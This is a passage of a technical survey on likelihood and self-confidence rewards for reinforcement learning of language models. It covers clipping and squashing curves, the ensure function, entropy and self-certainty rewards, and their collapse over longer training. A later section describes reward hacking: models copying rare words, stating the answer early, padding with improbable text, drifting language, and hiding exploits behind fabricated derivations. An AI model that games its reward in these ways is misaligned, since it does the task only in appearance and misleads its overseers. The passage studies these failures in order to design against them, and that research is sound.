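Normalisation also magnifies the differences between nearly equal scores. Yu and colleagues, who use a mean-probability reward, discard prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation, using a threshold that follows a moving average during training. Without this filter, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 55.1% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. They justify the filter by noting that their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a low standard deviation usually means that all the answers scored high or all scored low. With raw log-likelihoods, the same filter would keep the group −1, −2, −3 and −40, although nearly all of its spread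 comes from one answer.

### The ensure function

Cross-entropy games also use a nonlinear function to enforce constraints. The original penalty of minus infinity works for a benchmark but not for GRPO, since a group that contains minus infinity has no usable average. For a signed sum S that should be at least zero, Hongler and colleagues therefore use a softer rule called ensure, with a fixed number k greater than 1:

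reward = S / k if S ≥ 0, and k · S if S < 0

The rule follows from the adversarial rescaling described earlier if the opponent must choose a multiplier between 1/k and k. The opponent then hurts the player most by choosing 1/k when S is positive and k when S is negative.

With k = 2, a strategy that gives S = +3 half the time and S = −1 the other half gets an average reward of −0.25, because +3 becomes 1.5 and −1 becomes −2. Without the function, the average would be +1. The function therefore makes this strategy worse than one that reliably gives S = 0. In general, a strategy with equal chances of a gain and a loss has a positive average reward only if the gain is more than k² times the loss, or four times for k = 2, so training with the function favors caution.

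Caution matters only when the model can't fully control the score. A model that could always write the best text for each prompt would do so under any increasing function of the score. Real models lack this control because they sample their outputs and use one set of weights for thousands of prompts. A habit such as adding unusual details may satisfy the constraint comfortably on some prompts and break it on others, and the ensure function gives the failures more weight.

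The smaller slope above zero is meant to reduce the reward for exceeding the constraint, but GRPO can cancel this reduction. If all the answers in a group satisfy the constraint and S is the only reward, the function with k = 2 halves every score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving. Training then pushes S upwards as strongly as it would without the function. The halving still has an effect if the program adds another reward before normalising, or if the method only subtracts the average.

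The position of zero also matters. Hongler and colleagues give the example of a constraint that the judge should find it more natural for text s2 to come after text s1 than the reverse:

xent(s2 | s1 + "comes after") − xent(s1 | s2 + "comes after") ≥ 0

The two losses are on different texts. If s2 is longer or contains rarer words, so that its loss is 15 nats higher in any context, the difference starts near +15 whichever order is natural. A player who writes s2 could satisfy the constraint just by making s2 improbable. Subtracting the loss of each text on its own, as in the previous section's loss differences, would remove most of this bias.

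### Smooth curves

Several smooth functions can also compress a score. The exponential, e^S, turns a log-likelihood back into a probability. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−S), maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps it to a number between −1 and 1. The log-sigmoid, which is the logarithm of the sigmoid, approaches zero for high scores and almost equals the score for very low ones.

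A curve's slope shows how much the reward changes when the score improves slightly. Where the slope is close to zero, the function has saturated, and better answers get almost no extra reward. The last column of the table shows how each function treats risk. It gives the certain score that gets the same reward, on average, as a 50/50 gamble between +3 and −1. A value below 1, the gamble's average score, means that the function gives the safer option more reward.

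| Function of S | Slope at −4 | Slope at 0 | Slope at +4 | Certain score equal to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 0.018 | 1 | 55 | 2.33 |
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.45 |
| Tanh | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| Ensure, k = 2 | 2 | – | 0.5 | −0.13 |

The exponential encourages risk at every score, since its slope grows with the score, while the log-sigmoid encourages caution throughout. The sigmoid and tanh encourage caution above zero and risk below it, because making an already bad failure worse lowers the reward only slightly. Since tanh(S) equals 2 × sigmoid(2S) − 1, tanh(S) and sigmoid(2S) give identical advantages under full normalisation.

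All of these except the exponential need a sensible zero point, which a log-likelihood lacks. The sigmoid of a log-likelihood of −170 is practically zero, because for very negative scores the sigmoid is almost the same as the exponential. It therefore has the same problem as whole-answer probability, which is too small to be useful for long answers. One fix is to subtract a typical score for the prompt before applying the function and, for long texts, also divide by a typical spread.

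The next table applies some of these functions to the earlier group of four and shows the normalised advantages. Each score is increased by 2.5 before the sigmoid and log-sigmoid are applied, which moves the group's median to zero.

| Function | Score −1 | Score −2 | Score −3 | Score −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | −1.73 |
| Clip at −5 | 1.18 | 0.51 | −0.17 | −1.52 |
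| Exponential | 1.63 | −0.02 | −0.63 | −0.98 |
| Sigmoid | 1.19 | 0.55 | −0.25 | −1.49 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −1.73 |

The sigmoid behaves much like the clip but has no sharp corner. The exponential gives almost all the credit to the best answer. The log-sigmoid makes the problem slightly worse, because it compresses the good scores and leaves the bad one unchanged. It is useful for limiting suspiciously high scores, but a log-likelihood is unbounded only from below.

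### Evidence from learned reward models

Much of the interest in these curves comes from work on reward models trained on human preferences. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues subtract a reference score for the prompt from the reward and then apply the log-sigmoid. This puts more weight on improving poor answers than on raising scores that are already high. They report substantial improvements over using raw scores when training models to be both helpful and harmless.

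Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several such functions in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They concluded that a reward should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then leveling off. Their method applies a sigmoid to the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate was at least five points higher than those of competing methods, and it remained resistant to reward hacking over two passes through the training data.

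These results concern another kind of reward. Preference models usually learn scores for which the sigmoid of the difference between two answers estimates the chance that a person prefers one to the other. Applying the same function to log-likelihoods gives

sigmoid(log J(a) − log J(b)) = J(a) / (J(a) + J(b))

which is the probability that the judge would produce a rather than b if it had to produce one of them. This has a clear meaning, but it measures likelihood and not quality. It also saturates quickly for long texts. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.05 nats per token, the total difference is 10 nats, and the sigmoid is 0.99995.

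The main danger also differs, because a learned reward model can give ever higher scores to answers that people would dislike, while a log-likelihood can't exceed zero. Flattening the top of the range therefore makes sense for a learned reward model. It might still help a log-likelihood reward against padding and repetition, which have a lower mean loss than good writing, but the results for preference models can't establish this.

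### Evidence from likelihood rewards

The February 2026 comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues includes one of these curves, the exponential, which turns the log-probability of a reference answer into its probability. Using the probability instead of the log-probability made little difference to short answers when they were decoded greedily and improved them when they were sampled, but it stopped the model from learning long proofs.

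The same experiments show that a probability reward barely penalizes the model for becoming confidently wrong. On DeepScaleR, the untrained Qwen model had a perplexity of 13.1 on the reference answers. Training on log-probability reduced it to 1.8, while training on probability raised it to 15.3, even though both trained versions answered about 38% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding.

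The compression that stopped learning on long proofs also helps explain why the reasoning on short answers shrank at first under log-probability but not under probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that squashing small probabilities hid the untrained model's tendency to score higher when its reasoning was short.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the curve's shape, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract an average from the rewards but don't divide by the standard deviation. The exponential therefore also makes the updates smaller, especially on prompts where the right answer is improbable.

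JEPO uses the logarithm of a group's average probability, which limits the influence of bad samples without a fixed cut-off. Each sample's credit is the change in this value when the sample is included. If four pieces of reasoning give the answer log-probabilities of −1, −2, −3 and −40, their credits are 0.81, −0.01, −0.19 and −0.29. However bad the last sample becomes, its credit can't fall below log(3/4), or −0.29. On short answers with greedy decoding, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong advantage for JEPO over the plain log-probability reward and judged the extra complexity unjustified.

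Yu and colleagues test two other forms of squashing, the mean token probability and the likelihood of the whole answer. The first applies the exponential to each token's log-probability before averaging. Replacing it with the second cut accuracy on Minerva from 56.5% to 34.2%, and accuracy on TheoremQA fell by a similar amount.

Their other step subtracts the no-reasoning score and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GRPO cancels the subtraction, so only the clipping has an effect. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on Minerva and 2.7 points on TheoremQA. This is weak evidence for clipping, since the standard error of a single accuracy on the 747 TheoremQA questions is about 1.8 points. The step also sets its lower limit at the no-reasoning score, which is quite different from a limit on very unlikely tokens.

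Hongler and colleagues did not test the limit on each token or the ensure function, so the support for both comes from the reasoning about noise and from results for other rewards.

### What a limit costs

A limit on the total score gives every answer beyond it the same value. If four answers in a group score −8, −12, −20 and −40, clipping at −5 raises them all to −5, and the model learns nothing from them. This is most likely early in training or on hard prompts, where learning that −8 is better than −40 would be useful.

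A softer limit can keep some of the signal that a hard limit at −5 would remove. If the program counts only a tenth of whatever lies beyond −5, scores of −8, −12, −20 and −40 become −5.3, −5.7, −6.5 and −8.5. The scores stay in the same order and the worst answer no longer dominates, but the reward is still unbounded.

Clipping would hurt Frost Training more, because it uses the derivative of the judge's score to find better tokens. If a token in the later text has a loss above the limit, it contributes nothing to that derivative, even if a different bridge could make the token much more likely.

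Squashing also changes the optimum of training with a KL penalty. As described earlier, this optimum is proportional to ρ(y) · e^(R(y)/β) for a reward R. If all rewards lie within a range of width w, the final probabilities of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model can differ by a factor of at most e^(w/β). With β = 0.1, this maximum is about 22,000 for a sigmoid reward and about 5 × 10^21 for a score clipped to between −5 and 0, so training can still put almost all the probability on one answer despite a limit chosen to remove outliers.

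Squashing also doesn't correct a judge that ranks the wrong answer first. If a fluent false answer scores −12 and a true one −15, the false answer still scores higher under every smooth curve in the table. Clipping the total can at best make the two equal, as it does here at −10. A limit on each token can reverse the order, but only if very unlikely tokens caused the true answer's low score. Many exploits use fairly likely tokens, so no such limit prevents them.

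### Choosing a limit before training

Renard and colleagues chose a probability threshold by measurement, although theirs applied to the trained model's probabilities for replacement tokens and not to the reward. Before training, they tried thresholds from 0.01 down to 10^−12 on 2,048 prompts. The two highest, 0.01 and 0.0001, gave almost the same best scores and beat the rest, and they adopted 0.0001 as the more conservative of the two. A similar test can set the limit on a judge's losses:

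1. Sample at least eight answers to each of several hundred prompts from the untrained model. Record the judge's loss on every token, and do the same for some answers of known good quality.
2. Look at the losses on the good answers. Start with a limit that only about one token in a thousand exceeds, and compare it with the uniform-guess limit, which is 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000. A limit that affects many ordinary names and numbers is too strict.
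3. Score the same texts with a second judge of similar quality, or after harmless changes to the wording of the prompt. If the two sets of losses start to disagree by several nats above a certain level, the limit should be near that level.
4. Recompute the rewards and GRPO advantages with several limits, such as 7, 9, 12 and 15 nats, and with none. For each limit, count the groups in which the best answer changes, the groups in which all the scores become equal, and those in which one answer accounts for most of the spread.
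5. Read the pairs of answers whose order changes. If the clipped order is no better than the original, a different limit is unlikely to solve the problem. If a wide range of limits gives similar results, choose one in the middle.
6. Add a curve for the total score only if single answers still dominate their groups. Set its zero point to the median score for each prompt, and its scale to the typical spread within a group.
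7. During training, record the share of tokens that exceed the limit. If it rises steadily, the model is moving towards text that the judge scores poorly or unreliably, and the samples need reading before training continues.

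## When the judge is the trained model itself

Cross-Model Entropy (CME) uses a separate frozen model as the judge, and Frost Training uses a frozen copy of the trained model. RLP compares the model with a copy whose weights slowly follow its own. VeriFree uses the trained model itself, with its current weights, so it doesn't need a second network in memory or alignment between different tokenizers.

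VeriFree scores a reference answer that comes from outside the model, so if training makes that answer more likely, the model has learned something correct. A self-referential reward instead depends only on the model's own outputs and the probabilities it assigns to them. Researchers call training with such a reward reinforcement learning from internal feedback.

### A judge that moves with the model

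A frozen judge always gives the same answer the same score, so the trained model can raise its reward only by writing different answers. When the model judges itself, it can also raise its reward by assigning the same answers a higher probability. If an answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the log-probability reward rises from −0.51 to −0.01, even though the answer hasn't changed.

The gradient of the average reward contains both routes:

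∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

The first term of the gradient changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the scores of given answers. The second term is zero for a frozen judge. GRPO treats every score as a fixed number, so it omits this term. The model's confidence can still grow under GRPO, because reinforcing an answer raises the probability of its tokens and the next round of scoring uses the new weights. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested the second term by using a measure of confidence directly as the training loss. Accuracy rose at first, and then the model collapsed.

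A moving judge also weakens the KL penalty. With the reward log π(y) and a reference model ρ, the penalised objective simplifies to

(1 − β) E[log π(y)] + β E[log ρ(y)]

With the trained model as judge, the optimum for any β below 1 is to always write the reference model's single most likely text, whereas using a frozen copy of the reference model as judge leaves some variety. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.5. Training against the frozen copy ends at 78%, 17% and 5%, while training with the model as its own judge ends at 100% for the first answer. At β = 0.1, training against the frozen copy also puts more than 99% on the first answer, so the difference at the optimum is small.

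### Rewards for confidence

RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards low entropy. For an answer of T tokens, with pₜ the model's distribution over the next token at position t, the reward is

R = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

The entropy H is the loss the model expects on its own next token. One version of EM-RL, a method Agarwal and colleagues proposed in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), rewards low entropy at each token. A second version rewards the log-probability of the answer the model wrote, log π(y|x). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues divide this by the answer's length when they test it in *No Free Lunch* (2025). *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes the work by Agarwal and colleagues as the first study of entropy minimisation in the post-training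 of large language models.

Zhao and colleagues call their own method Intuitor. It rewards self-certainty, the average divergence of the model's predictions from a uniform distribution U over the vocabulary V:

R = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where KL(U ‖ pₜ) = (1/|V|) Σᵥ [−log pₜ(v)] − log |V|

This is the average loss over every token in the vocabulary, minus the loss of a uniform guess. The next table compares the two measures for a vocabulary of four tokens.

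| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.003 | 5.52 |

Between the last two rows, entropy has little room left to fall, but self-certainty more than doubles because it keeps rewarding the model for making unused tokens even less likely. A judge estimates these very low probabilities worst. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean self-certainty of about 55 for Qwen3-1.7B. If that figure is in nats, the average token in the vocabulary had a loss of about 67 nats, or a probability near 10^−29. Hongler and Emil's test, which clips every probability at one divided by the vocabulary size, would leave no positive reward.

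### Reported gains

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models with RENT and compared them with models rewarded only for putting the answer in the required format. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500, the AMC and AIME competitions, and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
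| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.3% | 37.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.7% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.1% | 57.7% | 60.1% |

RENT has the best average for every model, but the format reward alone gives about half of the total gain. RENT also trained the models on the test questions, without their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward by ten points for Mistral, but the two were within about a point for the other five models. The evidence is therefore stronger that RENT adapts a model to a known set of questions than that it teaches the model to reason about new ones.

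Zhao and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set without using the answers. Each cell below gives accuracy on MATH test problems, then on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 / 0.0 | 56.0 / 5.6 | 53.0 / 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 / 9.3 | 63.6 / 8.5 | 61.2 / 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 / 2.6 | 75.0 / 20.0 | 75.0 / 19.0 |
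| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 / 22.0 | 75.8 / 29.6 | 77.0 / 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 / 10.6 | 49.4 / 12.7 | 47.6 / 13.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 / 2.3 | 37.4 / 2.8 | 37.2 / 2.8 |

These are impressive results for a method that uses no reference answers. Zhao and colleagues also claim that Intuitor generalises better to programming, but only the two smallest models show a clear advantage. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that advantage depends on the KL penalty. The model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench with a penalty weight of β = 0.005 and 8.1% with no penalty, which was lower than its score before training.

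### Gains from random rewards

A confidence reward might also get credit for gains that almost any reward would produce. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, found that Qwen mathematics models can improve under random rewards. As a control, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward of 0 or 1 chosen by coin flip for each answer. The average score rose from 50.2% to 52.8%. The format reward produced the same average, and results under the two rewards differ by at most 0.4 points on any benchmark. The random reward's gain of 2.6 points is about a third of RENT's gain on this model.

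Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that the updates from correct answers add up while those from wrong answers cancel. This seems unlikely, because a coin-flip reward gives right and wrong answers the same average advantage. The gain must come from another part of training, possibly GRPO's clipping of probability ratios. Random rewards also don't always help. Zhao and colleagues found that they severely damaged the Qwen2.5-3B base model. CME used a random judge as a similar control.

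### What happens with longer training

Zhao and colleagues compared two judges: a frozen copy of the starting model and a judge updated along with the trained model. Around update 100, the model trained against the frozen copy learned to add an already-solved second problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty as measured by the copy, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training with the updated judge stayed stable, and they conclude that updating the judge prevents this kind of exploitation.

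That conclusion has not held up well in other experiments. Zhao and colleagues' main runs lasted only 58 updates for the two smaller Qwen models and 117 for the larger ones. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had improved steadily in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

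The speed of the decline varies. In another comparison by Lu and colleagues, Intuitor fell only from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7%. They also cite other papers that report early gains followed by decline under internal rewards, including *PRISM* and *Two Is Better than One*, both from 2026.

Zhang and colleagues tested self-certainty and both entropy rewards on three Qwen models. Performance generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below the starting point. Qwen2.5-Math, which had much more training in mathematics, kept improving.

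Zhang and colleagues' analysis of Qwen2.5-3B suggests that even the early gain was mostly formatting. After 20 updates, the number of correct MATH500 answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but the number correct in any format went from 291 to 289. They report that this second number then fell to 235 after 40 updates. However, their four categories at that point add up to 261 correct answers and 235 wrong ones, so the two totals were probably swapped. If so, the fall from the initial 291 was 30 answers rather than 56, which is still a clear decline.

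One proposed explanation for the decline is that the model moves from too little confidence to too much. High-entropy tokens include words such as "but" and "wait", which a model uses to question its own reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B's answers, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates. Using fewer of these words can help a model whose answers run past its length limit, but it can also make the model commit to its first idea. The explanation fits the timing of the decline, but the experiment didn't change the frequency of these words separately to test whether using fewer of them causes it.

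Other confidence rewards failed sooner. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B eventually wrote the same character whatever the prompt. Rewarding the summed log-probability made Qwen2.5-3B's answers shrink rapidly, and rewarding the average log-probability per token made Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers too long. Summed and averaged losses produce these length biases with any judge.

Training can be stopped before the decline, but finding the right moment takes labelled problems, which these methods were supposed to make unnecessary. Lu and colleagues chose checkpoints using labelled validation problems and still got mixed results. Intuitor raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 39.2% to 43.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, close to the 43.8% from an outcome reward. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it raised the average only from 24.7% to 24.9%, compared with 27.6% for the outcome reward.

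Lu and colleagues' own method, Selective Internal Feedback, reinforces answers more selectively. It sorts the self-certainty values of an answer's tokens from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows. One answer beats another if it wins at least eight windows, and it gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others. The method ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips groups whose rewards are all the same.

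Qwen3-1.7B averaged 46.6% on the 12 benchmarks at its best checkpoint and 45.3% at the end of training. When training simply rewarded the two most certain answers in each group, accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 75.9% and fell to 6.1% by the end. Comparing several parts of an answer evidently delays the decline, but it can't detect an error that the model makes confidently throughout.

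### The sharpening explanation

Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues that describes self-improvement in language models as sharpening: training concentrates probability on outputs that the model already favours. An update rule derived by Zhang and colleagues shows how this works in an idealised model that can adjust the probability of each answer separately. With step size η, one update gives

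π_new(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(η r(y))

If the reward is log π(y), the new distribution is proportional to π(y)^(1+η). When the judge is the model being trained, each update applies this power again, so k updates raise the starting probabilities to the power (1 + η)^k. If a frozen copy of the starting model is the judge instead, each update adds η to the exponent, which grows linearly to 1 + kη rather than exponentially.

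Suppose the model answers two questions, each with two possible answers. It initially gets the first right 60% of the time and the second 40%. With η = 0.1 and no KL penalty, the probability of the right answer changes as follows.

| Updates | First question, frozen copy | First question, moving judge | Second question, frozen copy | Second question, moving judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
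| 10 | 69% | 74% | 31% | 26% |
| 20 | 77% | 94% | 23% | 6% |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | 8% | nearly 0% |

The average reward is the same for both questions throughout training, so it doesn't show that training is helping on one and hurting on the other. The effect on benchmark accuracy depends on the mix of questions. With 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second, accuracy starts at 54% and approaches 70%, the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

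This explains why confidence rewards can work without any new information, and why they work best where a model is already competent. It also fits an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% instruction-tuned weights (starting entropy 0.49 or more) improved under the self-certainty reward. A blend with 20% (0.44) and the instruction-tuned model itself (0.38) barely improved, presumably because their distributions were already sharp. RENT's gains on instruction-tuned models are a partial exception.

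The two-answer example can't explain a fall to zero, because accuracy there never drops below the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. But the log-probability reward favours the most probable text, which may not contain the most probable answer. Suppose the model reaches the right answer by six different solutions, each with a probability of 10%, and the wrong answer by one solution with a probability of 40%. Squaring the seven probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% cuts the right answer's share from 60% to 27%. Real models also use the same weights for every prompt, so a habit that raises confidence on some questions, such as repetition, can spread to the rest.

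Rewarding agreement among final answers avoids the problem of multiple solutions. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, a 2025 method, gives a reward of 1 to the most common answer in a group. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 27.1% with this method and 24.9% with Intuitor. But the method reinforces any error that most samples share, and it needs final answers that a program can compare.

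### What an independent judge rules out

Gorbett and Shirazi say that CME's reward "cannot be gamed through self-consistency" because the judge is independent of the trained model. This is right in the sense that agreement among the model's samples doesn't by itself raise the reward, and becoming more confident in an answer doesn't change that answer's score.

However, a judge with separate weights can easily favour the same misconception as the trained model, because developers train most language models on overlapping text from the web. A separate judge helps when it favours the right answer to a question that the trained model usually gets wrong. Suppose the trained model gives the right answer 40% of the time, and a frozen judge assigns that answer a probability of 45% and the wrong answer 55%. After 50 updates with the rule above, the trained model's probability of giving the right answer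 falls to 20%. If the judge instead assigns the right answer 70%, that probability rises to 98%.

Reinforcement learning with any judge works by re-weighting answers that the model samples, and an independent judge can only supply different weights. Gorbett and Shirazi argue that a self-confidence reward "can only re-weight what the generator already finds likely", but this limit also applies to a reward from an independent judge.

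Their experiments don't isolate the effect of independence, because the Gemma judge that did best was also much larger than the trained model. A fairer test would compare judges of similar ability that differ in how often they share the trained model's errors. A judge with completely different errors would still be a fixed target if its weights were frozen. The copy in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was frozen when the model learned to add solved problems.

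## How a trained model exploits the judge

A frozen judge has the same weaknesses throughout training, while the trained model samples thousands of answers and learns from those that score well. Besides the repetition and growing confidence described earlier, the model can learn several other habits that raise its score without doing the task. Which habits work depends mostly on who wrote the text the judge scores and what information that writer had.

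### Copying rare words

In Hongler and Emil's reverse-prompt game, a prompt can win by repeating rare words from the story. An unusual surname might have a loss of 13.8 nats where it first appears in the story, but only 2 nats if the prompt already contains it, because language models learn that names recur. Five such words would reduce the total loss by 59 nats without describing the story. The prompt then looks like a list of names and odd words.

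Hongler and colleagues list several remedies: a length cap, a ban on words shared with the story, a fixed passage between the prompt and the story, and a penalty of half the prompt's own loss. A length cap stops the player from copying the whole story, but the story's rarest words still fit within it.

If the judge enforces the ban, a player can also win by finding prompts the judge misclassifies. Code that looks for exact matches avoids this problem, but it misses misspellings and translations. It also bans words like "the", which makes grammatical prompts hard to write.

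The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect of the charge. A prompt's value is how much it lowers the loss on the story.

| Prompt | Value (nats) | Prompt's own loss (nats) | Score with half charge | Score with full charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copied rare words | 59 | 69 | 24.5 | −10 |
| Short summary | 25 | 30 | 10 | −5 |
| No prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The half charge narrows the gap, but copying still scores higher. Under a full charge, the summary scores higher than the copied words, and the empty prompt scores higher than both. If the judge gave the two texts the same total loss in either order, no prompt could beat the empty one under a full charge, because a prompt couldn't lower the other text's loss by more than its own loss. The half charge is therefore useful mainly in combination with the ban.

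Hongler and colleagues also describe a game that rewards a prompt for making several texts likely and penalizes it for being likely after each of them. Copying a word from one text scores badly because the word helps predict only that text and is easy to predict after it. But a good summary of the texts' common theme is also easier to predict after each text, so too large a penalty would discourage it as well.

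### Stating the answer in the reasoning

Rewards based on a reference answer, such as the one used by Piao and Park, usually don't restrict the reasoning that comes before the answer. If the reasoning already includes "the answer is 6", a reference answer of 6 is easy to predict.

A model can raise its reward by stating the answer in its text. How serious this is depends on whether the model has seen the answer. In VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning without seeing the answer, so it has to work out or guess the answer before it can state it, and a wrong guess lowers the reward. A lucky guess can get as much reward as a derivation, but this is also true with an outcome reward. The problem is much worse when a model writes hints for a solution it can see, because the hint that gets the highest reward is then the solution itself.

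*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares student models trained on reasoning written with and without the answer visible. It calls reasoning "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in the first 20% of the text. Training on reasoning written with the answer visible, rather than without it, raised the share of answer-first solutions to MATH-500 problems from 36.5% to 48.7% in one student and from 35.8% to 45.2% in another. It also made the students' solutions longer and less accurate, although the reasoning they had learned from was shorter.

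The training was supervised, so it doesn't show how often a likelihood reward produces the habit. With rates of about 36%, an early answer is also weak evidence of leakage in any single case. A small number can easily appear in the working by chance.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses a judge's loss to detect leakage. A refiner model rewrites questions so that a solver model can answer them, and the refiner's reward is the solver's accuracy minus a leak penalty. The judge measures the perplexity of the correct answer directly after the original question and directly after the rewritten one, and the penalty applies if the relative drop exceeds a threshold. A drop from 20 to 15 might pass, while a drop from 20 to 1.2 probably means the rewritten question contains the answer. The hint rewards described earlier increase with this drop. The penalty makes sense here because the solver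 reasons before answering, so a good rewrite can help it without making the answer immediately obvious. But clarifying an easy question could also trigger the penalty.

Selecting reasoning by likelihood can make leakage worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called P2S, which shows a model the reference answer, has it generate solutions, filters them, and keeps the solution that makes that answer most likely. This selection favours solutions that state the answer, unless the filter has already removed them.

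*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no process or format reward unless the output has one marked section of reasoning followed by one marked answer. This stops the model from blurring the boundary between the two, but the model can still state the answer inside the reasoning. The method also computes the answer's log-likelihood after every step, so an answer stated early could show up as a sudden jump near the start.

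*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, which is visible in the written reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the model hides the exploit behind a plausible but fabricated derivation. Implicit hacking is a further limit on any check of the written reasoning, and a search for early answers would miss it.

### Improbable text

Some games reward a high loss to encourage originality, but the winning texts tend to look random. Limiting each token's loss reduces the gain from such texts but doesn't make them meaningful.

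A better design rewards only surprise that another text explains. Hongler and Emil suggest looking for a story whose ending is surprising after the beginning alone, provided that the whole story, including its middle, stays coherent. One way to write this as a reward is

xent(end | beginning) − xent(end | beginning, middle)

A random ending might have a loss of 180 nats without the middle and 178 with it, for a score of 2. A good twist might have losses of 60 and 35, for a score of 25.

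This invites copying again if the player writes both the middle and the end. A random string that appears in both might have a loss of 180 nats without the middle and 10 with it, for a score of 170. Charging for the middle helps only if the charge is large enough. If the string has loss L the first time and c the second, and the charge is w times the loss on the middle, the score is

L − c − wL = (1 − w)L − c

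With the half charge (w = 0.5), the score keeps rising as the string gets longer or stranger. Copying stops raising the score only when w reaches 1. In the reverse-prompt game, the story limits how many rare words a player can copy, but a player who writes both texts can add as many as the length cap allows.

### Language drift

A trained model can also learn to write messages that raise the score but make no sense to people. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, using two small translation models. The first translated French image captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. The first model's reward was the log-probability the second gave to the correct German caption. The German caption was therefore the target text, and the English message acted as a hint.

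Both models had already learned from human translations, so the messages started out as English, but nothing in this reward kept them English. Lee and colleagues then tried adding two more rewards. One was the log-likelihood of the message under a separate English language model. The other, which they call visual grounding, used a model that matches pictures with captions to measure how well the message identified the captioned picture. The table gives BLEU scores, and those for the joint training are averages over three runs.

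| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, no added reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model (WikiText) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model (WikiText) and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, with language model (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
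| Both, with language model (captions) and pictures | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Joint training without an added reward improved the German by 8.2 points and worsened the English by 14.8. Training only the second model improved the German by 6.1 points, so most of the improvement didn't require the English to change.

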